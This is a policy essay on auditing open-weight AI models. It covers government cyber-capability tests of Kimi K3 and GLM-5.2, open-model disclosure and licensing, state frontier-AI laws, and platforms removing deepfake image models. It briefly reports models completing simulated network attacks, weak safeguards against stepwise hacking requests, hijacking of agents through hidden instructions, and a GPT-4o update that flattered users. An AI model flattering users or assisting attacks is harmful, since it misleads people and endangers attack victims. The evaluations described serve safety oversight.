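Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. Two government bodies tested it in the interval: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

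The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. It measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open model at hacking, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The leading closed models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

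In the second test, The Last Ones, a model has to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone told it to and gave it access to the network. The simulated network was easier to attack than real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

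Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off some of the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are on in the public versions. A criminal therefore can't easily use the leading US models to complete the 28.5 steps they managed in testing, but can use Kimi K3 to complete its 17 with little resistance. This makes the gap in what an attacker can use smaller than the gap in the scores.

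UK AISI and CAISI had to test a hosted version of Kimi K3 because the weights weren't out yet, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of hacking tests. They published nothing on biology, or on what the model could do if an attacker trained it further. They also had no power over Moonshot, a Beijing company, so they couldn't demand its training data or its own safety results, or make it wait. Their published assessment contains no request for a delay. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July (Callahan, 2026, *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'*). If the results had been alarming, the institutes would have had four days to persuade Moonshot to wait or to warn everyone else.

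Public weights then let others test the model. On 10 August, a single researcher, Agarwal, published *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (2026), which covers subjects the governments had left out, including honesty, persuasion and whether the model can detect that it is being tested. Agarwal compared Moonshot's hosted version with the public weights running on another company's servers. The hosted version had a filter in front of it and reasoned before answering, while the other had no such filter and had its reasoning switched off, so a difference in their results could come from either the filter or the reasoning.

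### GLM-5.2, tested after release

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. By 25 June, the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep had both tested it and found it level with leading US models on their hacking and investigation benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's much longer study, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release.

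CAISI didn't need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. To make sure it had set up the model correctly, it first reproduced two of the scores Z.ai had published. It then checked Z.ai's claim that the model's coding ability lay between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. One of CAISI's tests involves rewriting programs in another language, and it is private, so a developer can't have trained its model on the questions. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent on that test and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent. CAISI judged the Chinese model significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6.

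CAISI also reported results in three areas where Z.ai had published none: hacking benchmarks, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, in which instructions hidden in something like an email take over an AI agent. GLM-5.2 resisted all the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried. The safeguard results were mixed. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the US models did.

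In starker results from SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. SaferAI's findings and CAISI's may be compatible, because CAISI deliberately and clearly stated a criminal purpose in its malicious requests, and a request without one is easier to mistake for legitimate security work. Z.ai had published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, so outsiders had no promises to hold the company to.

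CAISI uses a method from school examinations to compare models tested on different tasks. The method gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model 400 points above the task's difficulty would succeed ten times out of eleven.

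CAISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's overall ability draws on many tasks across several fields. Kimi K3's position on the hacking scale comes from ExploitBench alone and is much less certain. Individual scores also vary a little between assessments. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own study and 24 percent in the joint assessment two weeks later.

More seriously, the government tests didn't cover altered versions of the models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 only with its built-in safeguards intact, and for this reason describes its safeguards results as a lower bound. Casper and colleagues' standard would require the harder test that OpenAI gave its own model, and CAISI had the weights needed to run it.

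CAISI isn't neutral either. It belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival, and it chooses its questions accordingly. After Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, CAISI measured how often the model agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and found that it did so about 26 percent of the time in Chinese and 7 percent in English. This is legitimate to measure, but a Chinese or European auditor might have begun with a different question. CAISI did give credit when its results supported it, calling GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at its release. Anyone who doubts the findings can download the same weights and repeat the public tests.

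| Model | Who tested it | Access | Timing | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI | Weights and OpenAI's training system | Before release | Contributed to the decision to release |
| gpt-oss | METR, reviewing the method | Draft paper, data descriptions and sample transcripts | Before release | Improved the tests, no say in the decision |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Released model | Results five weeks after release | None possible |
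| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Public weights on its own servers | Report dated 22 days after release | None possible |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Hosted version | Results four days before the weights | None visible |
| Kimi K3 | Agarwal | Hosted version and public weights | Results two weeks after the weights | None possible |

The developer itself ran the only test known to have influenced a release. After release, the public institutes seem to be the strongest auditors, since they have the computing power, private test questions and security specialists that small groups lack. Before release, they depend on the developer's cooperation or on what they can learn from a hosted version.

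### How much time the lag gives

Auditors can often anticipate a dangerous ability in open models, because closed models usually acquire it first. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months for open models released in most of 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test, short tasks and long attacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. On The Last Ones, a long attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly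 shorter.

In October 2026, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put open models six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, based on the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch AI uses its own scale, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened again. In May, it had found a four-month lag in general ability. UK AISI warns that its own estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

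Auditors have enough time to prepare an audit in the four to seven months between a closed model appearing and an open model catching up. They can build tests for a new ability and try them on the closed models that already have it. They can also agree in advance what result would be alarming, book computing time and tell defenders what to expect. But nobody knows beforehand which open model will catch up or exactly when.

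Once an open model is ready, far less time remains to test it before its weights are released. Kimi K3 spent eleven days as a hosted service before its weights came out. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's full study of GLM-5.2 took up to 22 days from release to finished report. An assessment of that size would fit into either interval only if most of the preparation had been done beforehand. Malicious training of the kind OpenAI did would be even harder to fit in.

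Results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could finish a simulated network without hints. Less than a year later, an open model finished one, though on a different test. Some findings arrive late however well auditors prepare. On 29 October 2026, eleven weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, Epoch AI reported that the model had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 per release.

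### What public weights open to an auditor

An audit that only queries the model proves less than one that also examines how the company works. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* to make such differences clear.

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system.
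- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information. They take less on the company's word and look at its risks as a whole.
- Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and, in the near term, level 2 for the most advanced companies. They define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, which would include GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and SaferAI, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

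Anyone can examine the inner workings of a model with public weights, while auditors of a closed model have to negotiate that access with its developer. Auditors of an open model can also choose their own questions and publish the answers without sending them to the developer first. METR could do neither when it reviewed OpenAI's work. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. A finding about one set of open weights remains true of those weights because a downloaded copy stays the same, though every altered copy needs its own test.

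A model's weights don't contain a record of how the developer made them. In biological safety, for example, removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the more promising protections for open models, and several studies have found that it works. Yet when Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a similar OpenAI model with about twice as much biology in some of its training data, they found no clear benefit. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter, but they can't easily compare the cases because developers often don't publish how much data they removed, and an auditor can't simply work out that figure from the weights.

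The higher assurance levels depend on such information. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see training and computing records, examine how a company protects its models from theft, and interview staff about safety decisions. They also want audits to cover models the company uses only internally. An outsider with the weights may know more about GLM-5.2 itself than an invited auditor would at level 1, but almost nothing about why Z.ai considered it safe to release.

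Open developers could also invite auditors in, and Z.ai did so to some extent when it let security partners test GLM-5.3 early. But Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.ai co-wrote, would base the amount of scrutiny on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. They call for an outside audit of models that surpass the closed frontier, standard tests and shared safety guidance for models that match it, and simplified checks for models well below it. Since the leading open models trail by months, hardly any would need an outside audit. That makes sense if closed models already offer attackers the same abilities, but the Kimi K3 results suggest that they often don't, at least for people who can't get past a closed model's safeguards.

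### Money, legal protection and reporting flaws

Auditors paid by a developer have a reason to keep it happy. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body with government-approved standards would oversee the auditors. Brundage and colleagues also want other ways to fund audits, so that auditors depend less on the companies they examine.

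With open weights, auditors can start work without a contract with the developer, but nobody is obliged to pay them. Governments fund UK AISI and CAISI, and SaferAI is a non-profit. Some tests are cheap enough for small groups. UK AISI estimates that one full run of The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 at the developer's advertised price, compared with roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Imitating a well-funded attacker would cost much more, since OpenAI assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars. If governments want independent tests of that kind, they will probably have to run or fund them.

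Brundage and colleagues also want safe harbours for people who test AI systems in good faith. These differ from the safe harbours that would shield developers from lawsuits over their models. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to auditors who follow established good practice, and want to avoid leaving victims with nobody to hold liable. Public weights reduce one risk for researchers, because they can test the model without an account that the developer could close if it objected to their questions.

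A thorough audit of an open model may leave the auditor with a more harmful version than the one in circulation. OpenAI kept its altered version of gpt-oss private and described its methods only in outline. Any legal protection for outsiders who do the same work should require them to guard the result just as carefully.

Auditors also need someone to report flaws to, and for a closed model that is the developer, who can act for every user at once. Casper and colleagues recall that OpenAI reverted to an earlier version of GPT-4o in 2025, after outside evaluations found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI couldn't have done the same with gpt-oss, which was downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

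A report about an open model therefore has to reach hosting platforms, modifiers and deployers as well as the developer. Tse and colleagues suggest shared systems for early warning and incident response, but acknowledge that these wouldn't show developers everything that happens to their models. In ordinary software security, researchers often keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. Secrecy achieves less when many copies will never receive a fix, though it can still give deployers time to add filters. Sometimes the people who most need to know have no connection to the model. After Epoch AI's tests of GLM-5.3, for example, the makers of Firefox could do more than Z.ai to protect users, by delivering security fixes sooner after publishing their code.

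## What developers disclose and the terms they attach

Outsiders who have a model's weights still depend on the developer to tell them what training data it used, which other models it used in training and what its own safety tests found. Most developers put this information, if they publish it, in a model card. They also attach a licence and sometimes an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. Two groups of researchers have counted what developers publish, and their results give little reason to leave disclosure entirely to developers.

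### Five hundred model cards

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They looked for words about safety, a use policy and a licence. They took their safety keywords from a framework in which the US standards agency NIST sorts the risks of generative AI into twelve categories.

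| What the documentation included | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card in any form | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The figure for use policies is low partly because Chae and colleagues counted only policies mentioned in a model card or licence, which excluded Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen. Qwen models make up 19.2 percent of the sample, so including them would roughly double the share of models covered by a use policy, to about 40 percent. The rule is still reasonable, since a policy that users never see is unlikely to influence them.

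Chae and colleagues then compared each model's downloads with the number of governance keywords in its documentation and found no sign that the two rise together. R², the share of the variation in one quantity that a fitted curve accounts for, stayed below 0.01 for every type of curve they tried. A positive relationship would be expected if users favoured well-documented models or if developers took more care over their most popular ones.

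The developer's identity was a much better predictor. Cards from Meta and Google contained many of the keywords, while Qwen cards contained few. When Chae and colleagues grouped the cards by text similarity, cards from the same developer tended to end up together. They conclude that developers' own habits, rather than user demand, determine the documentation. That is probably right, but every model in the sample was popular, so the study can't show whether popular models have better documentation than obscure ones.

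Keyword counting is also a crude measure. The keywords for chemical, biological and nuclear risks include any word that begins with "capabilit", and those for information security include "capabilities" and "availability". A card that only praises a model's reasoning capabilities would count under both headings. These were the two most common categories, with 256 and 288 models, but the number of cards that discuss weapons or hacking is probably lower. But the count also misses anything a developer published only in a separate technical report.

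Counting keywords also doesn't establish whether a statement is true or useful. For example, "We did not test for bias" and "we tested for bias in forty languages" both contain the word "bias". Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often rely on general disclaimers, such as a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developer tested or how the model failed.

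Cards also rarely disclose what Chae and colleagues call a model's heritage. Many developers train a model on another model's answers, or have another model grade its answers. The new model can pick up behaviors this way, including when to refuse a request, and people who build on it can't tell where those behaviors came from. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, describes how poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risk from the developer to the institution that adopts the model.

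### Why use policies are hard to enforce

Suppose a developer releases a model under the Apache 2.0 licence and posts a policy on its own website that forbids fraud. A company downloads the weights from Hugging Face and uses them to run a scam. The company has broken the law, but Chae and colleagues explain why the developer would struggle to enforce its policy.

A company that uses an open model may never have agreed to the developer's use policy. An open-source licence is a one-sided grant of permission, so it works without anyone's consent, but a use policy restricts people and generally binds only those who accepted it or had proper notice of it. American courts have been sceptical of terms that a website only links to, as in a 2014 ruling involving the bookseller Barnes & Noble, and someone who downloads a model from Hugging Face may never visit the developer's website.

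The licence also conflicts with the policy. Apache 2.0 gives everyone broad rights to use, change and share the work, and lists all the conditions for passing it on. Chae and colleagues argue that a separate document therefore cannot take any of those rights away. Apache 2.0 covers 223 of the 500 models, and 61.4 percent have a permissive licence of some kind. For Qwen, Alibaba combines permissive licences with a separate usage policy, the arrangement most likely to fail.

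Some developers avoid this conflict by writing the restrictions into the licence. Meta does this for Llama and can end the licence of anyone who breaks its terms. But such licences may be hard to enforce through copyright, which open-source licences rely on. Copyright requires a human author, and no settled precedent establishes that model weights qualify. If they don't, the developer would have to rely on contract law, which would again raise the question of whether users had consented to the terms.

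Even a valid policy is of little use if the developer can't detect breaches, and the developer of an open model usually learns about misuse only if a victim, journalist or researcher reports it.

### A safety card and a new licence

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for every open model. The developer would name the base model and any other models that supplied training examples or feedback. It would report how the model responds to a plainly harmful request, to the same request in different words, to role play and to pressure that builds over several messages. It would also report how much effort removing the safeguards takes and what nobody has tested. Anyone who modifies the model would have to repeat the safety tests and update the card.

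This would give deployers and auditors much more useful information than a general disclaimer, but it would be long. Chae and colleagues acknowledge research showing that compulsory notices, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people. They reply that those notices are written for ordinary consumers, but model card readers usually have technical skills. They also accept that developers may report selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms.

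Their second proposal is a revised Apache licence that would refer to models and their outputs instead of software, require every copy to include the model card, and attach a use policy. A developer could end the licence of anyone who seriously breached the policy. However, the licence would also disclaim any warranty about where the training data came from, so a deployer misled by that part of the safety card might have little recourse.

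Chae and colleagues adopt Meta's rules for Llama 4 as their policy instead of writing their own. That would make one company's choices a common standard, although they cite the criticism that private companies set such rules alone. The five existing policies they compare, including Llama's, Qwen's and DeepSeek's, all forbid illegal acts, harm and deception, but differ on matters such as automated decisions and medical uses.

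Open-source advocates would object to any such licence, whoever wrote the policy. The Open Source Initiative's definition prohibits discrimination against fields of endeavour, so an open-source licence can't allow a program to be used in medicine but not in weapons. This rule lets people combine and share software without checking whether the original author would approve of each use. A ban on hacking tools could also worry security researchers who use them to find flaws. Chae and colleagues answer that clear rules would reduce legal uncertainty for researchers.

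The objection seems strong, because criminals would ignore the restrictions that honest users obey. A restrictive licence might still help a developer act against a company that openly breaks the rules, but Chae and colleagues don't expect much from lawsuits either. They also suggest making users acknowledge safety information before download, letting communities report abuse and having platforms remove models with a record of misuse. Platforms could do all of that under their own terms, without changing any model's licence. The safety card looks like the more valuable half of the proposal.

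### What the Transparency Index adds

The Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses companies instead of individual model cards. Its third and newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), awards a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses. Of these, 34 concern the resources behind a model, such as data, computing and cost; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use and effects afterwards.

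The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies reported on themselves, and for the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two team members scored every item separately and agreed 89.4 percent of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

| Developers, by main model | Scores out of 100 | Mean | Median |
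|---|---|---|---|
| Open | IBM 95, AI21 Labs 66, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 | 50 | 32 |
| Closed | Writer 72, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, Mistral 18, Midjourney 14, xAI 14 | 35 | 37 |

Open developers have a higher mean score than closed ones, but much of the difference comes from IBM. The median open developer scores slightly lower than the median closed one. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues consider the most prominent open developers of 2025, average only 30.

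These three companies disclosed a good deal about the models themselves. Each received three of the four points for basic information such as size and architecture, while Google, OpenAI and Amazon received none. They disclosed much less about risks. Out of five points in that category, Alibaba received none and DeepSeek and Meta received one each, compared with three each for Anthropic and OpenAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek also received no points for monitoring after release, which includes ways to report flaws and misuse.

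An open developer often can't know how people use its model. In many cases, it can still earn a point on the index by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The drop partly reflects stricter scoring, since 55 of the 100 indicators were new. But some companies clearly withdrew information, which they can do at any time because disclosure is voluntary. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and it published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

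Developers can also decline to submit transparency reports. The share of companies that agreed to submit them fell from 74 to 30 percent in one year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index has no score for Z.ai (listed as Zhipu), the developer of GLM-5.2, because the company didn't respond. It also has no score for Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3.

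Commercial demand seems to produce disclosure in some cases. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses average 68 points, more than twice the average of those that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risk and therefore want more information. A company buying from IBM can ask for that information before signing a contract, but someone who downloads a free model has no such leverage. This may help explain why Chae and colleagues found no link between popularity and documentation.

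### What California and New York require

Some American states no longer rely on companies to volunteer information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers who use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, including their later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, sets out two levels of duty:

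- Every developer above the computing threshold must publish a short report by the time it releases a new model. The report covers the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use.
- Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, counting affiliated companies, must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also publish a framework for managing such risks and follow it.

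A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Sexual images made without consent, biased answers and privacy breaches on a smaller scale fall outside that definition. Developers can put the required information in a model card. They can also remove trade secrets if they describe and justify what they removed.

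SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify what a good assessment contains. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. A company can therefore comply with a much weaker assessment than a competitor's, as long as it describes the assessment honestly.

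Few open developers have to comply. Chae and colleagues say the law does not cover most open models because the few models known or expected to exceed the threshold of 10²⁶ operations are closed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or part of a word). A model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Newer open models such as Kimi K3 are very large and may come closer, but only their developers know exactly how much computing they used.

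People who modify someone else's model also seem to fall outside SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer by the amount of computing the person has used or intends to use, and fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Yet a modifier can remove the safeguards that the original developer described in its report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. It covers the same kinds of model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) describes a similar $500 million revenue test. The law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A foreign company's open model could meet that description if someone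 ran it in New York, but its developer would still have to exceed the computing threshold.

The most promising difference may be New York's regulator, the Department of Financial Services. It has broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore specify what a useful risk summary contains.

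Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but Congress may override all of these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft would also override them, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

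The computing threshold spares small companies and researchers from paperwork, and developers can tell in advance whether it will apply to them. But it is a poor guide to danger. When the UK and US institutes tested Kimi K3, it completed a simulated attack on a company network, and it would matter little to attackers whether its training had taken more or less than 10²⁶ operations. California's lawmakers recognised that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. It must also consider whether outsiders can verify which developers the law covers, which is difficult when the test depends on a company's private computing records.

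A better rule for open models would add a trigger based on a model's performance on standard tests, because anyone with the weights can repeat them. Chae and colleagues suggest linking duties to a mix of computing, test performance and scale of use. The basic card could apply to every widely distributed open model, and the expensive safety tests only to the most capable ones. The EU's AI Act also combines computing thresholds with documentation duties, though it exempts many open-source models from those duties.

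### Disclosure by companies that use the models

Only the company that builds a model into its product, or that company's supplier, can disclose which model the product uses. Airline passengers, for example, couldn't learn from even a perfect model card which model had rebooked their flight. In a joint report published on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track".

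The committees' chairmen compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which Congress spent $5 billion to replace. The government could locate that equipment, but a company can download an AI model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The seven-month congressional investigation obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and inventory. Evidence from three companies can't show how common this is across the economy, and the committee chairmen clearly regard Chinese AI as a threat. Their finding about tracking is more convincing than their broader warnings, because even congressional committees had to request internal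 documents to learn which models three well-known companies were using.

The report's twelve recommendations include an AI bill of materials, which lists a product's components, and a standard for where companies get their models. The report also recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

The Trump administration was considering a simpler plan that would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The aim was to discourage use of the models without banning them. As of 18 November, it wasn't clear whether the plan had much support within the administration or would become a formal rule.

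Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer-service agent. The company says it relies overwhelmingly on American models and runs its few Chinese ones only through approved American providers, with the data kept separate. A notice that Airbnb uses Chinese AI might lead customers to assume, wrongly, that their messages go to China. A model's origin can still matter, for example if its answers reflect a government's views, but the country alone is weak evidence of how safe a product is.

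It would be more useful to require every deployer to name its base model, the version and whoever modified it, whatever country they came from. If researchers then found a serious flaw in one version of Qwen, its deployers would know to act. A public list could help attackers choose a target, so companies might publish the model's name and give the full details only to regulators and business customers. Deployers would still need accurate information from their suppliers, because a bill of materials wouldn't help if an earlier supplier had renamed the model.

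### Who should define, publish and check

Developers have to publish most of the information because nobody else has it. They shouldn't decide alone what to publish, since they would be choosing which of their own weaknesses to reveal. This evidence best supports dividing responsibility differently for each kind of disclosure.

| Disclosure | Who defines it | Who publishes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
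| Training data and heritage | Regulators, with a standard form | Developers, and modifiers for their changes | Auditors with access to company records |
| Safety tests and known failures | Standards bodies, with independent testers | Developers and modifiers | Public institutes and researchers, using the weights |
| Licence and use policy | Developers, using standard wording | Developers | Hosting platforms, for missing or conflicting terms |
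| Models inside products | Regulators | Deployers | Regulators and business customers |

Training data is the hardest of these to get published. Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to reveal less, and many regard their data and computing as trade secrets. IBM shows that a company can publish nearly everything, but it put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at just $10 million, so it probably had less to protect than a frontier company. Regulators could let developers give the most sensitive details to an auditor in confidence and publish a summary. Developers have much less excuse for keeping safety tests secret, because outsiders can download an open model and run their own.

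Checking whether developers have published the required information needn't cost much. On average, Wan and colleagues' AI agent found details their team had missed on 13 indicators per company, but it missed details the team had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to review its work. A hosting platform or a small non-profit could use such an agent to find incomplete cards, leaving experts more time to test whether the claims in the complete ones are true.

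## What hosting platforms and outside investigators have found and removed

Although nobody can recall an open model, it is still possible to delete copies, close accounts and switch off tools that run it. The best evidence on who does this concerns sexual images of real people and of children, where open models have done the clearest harm. Casper and colleagues report that altered open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Much of what the public knows about these models comes from academics, a European non-profit and a few journalists, who watched the hosting platforms from outside.

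### Models made to imitate real people

In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) counted the models that people share for making images of a particular person. All three were then at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Hawkins also worked at Google DeepMind. They began with Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and found 34,439 models that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022.

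Four in five of these models were LoRA adapters, small add-on files that teach an existing image model one new subject. Some uploaders reported training them on as few as 20 photographs, and according to one tutorial, training takes 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Not all the subjects were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

The count relies on uploaders' tags, so it could be too high or too low. In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected data on 231,252 Civitai models and used the site's own flag to identify models of real people. They estimated that these made up about 15 percent of the 221,304 adapters, or roughly 33,000, which is close to the Oxford figure.

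Hawkins and colleagues manually labelled 15,349 variants of two popular open image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. They left out variants that hardly anyone used.

| Platform and base model | Variants examined | Made to imitate a real person | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai, Stable Diffusion | 7,119 | 799 | 11% |
| Civitai, Flux | 3,072 | 1,085 | 35% |
| Hugging Face, Stable Diffusion | 3,872 | 11 | 0.3% |
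| Hugging Face, Flux | 1,286 | 186 | 14% |

About 96 percent of the imitations were of women. None of the model cards that Hawkins and colleagues examined on Hugging Face mentioned consent. For ethical reasons, they generated no images, so they inferred sexual purposes from the models' names, tags and descriptions. On Civitai, 14.5 percent of the models tagged "Celebrity" were also tagged "sexy".

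Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people but didn't ban models that could make them, so someone uploading such a model could comply by choosing modest preview images. Hugging Face's policy, as Hawkins and colleagues quote it, went further and forbade content published without the consent of the people it showed. That may partly explain why the shares in the table differ so much, though the two sites also attract different users, and the Civitai sample contained only adapters.

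Civitai was stricter about images of children. Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for making photorealistic images of minors. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images and removing another five to ten models a month. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that a platform can enforce a clear rule when it looks for violations itself.

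### Abuse images in the training data

In 2023, Thiel and colleagues at the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of web images that many developers had used to train image models. LAION, the non-profit behind it, withdrew its datasets, cleaned them and released them again, according to Wagner and Cetinic.

Cleaning the collection helped only developers who used the new version. It didn't change models that people had already trained and downloaded, or affect adapters, whose makers use their own small collections and rarely disclose them. But the Stanford team could make its discovery only because LAION had published the data, and outsiders can't inspect a private training set this way.

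### How Civitai came to ban these models

Civitai once encouraged its users to make models of real people. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a feature that let users offer virtual currency for the best model of any person or thing they requested. At least one request was for a model of a private person with no significant online presence.

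In December 2023, 404 Media reported that executives at OctoML, a company that generated images for Civitai, had said that some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography". The two companies announced new safeguards, described in *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. Days later, OctoML stopped working with Civitai, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*.

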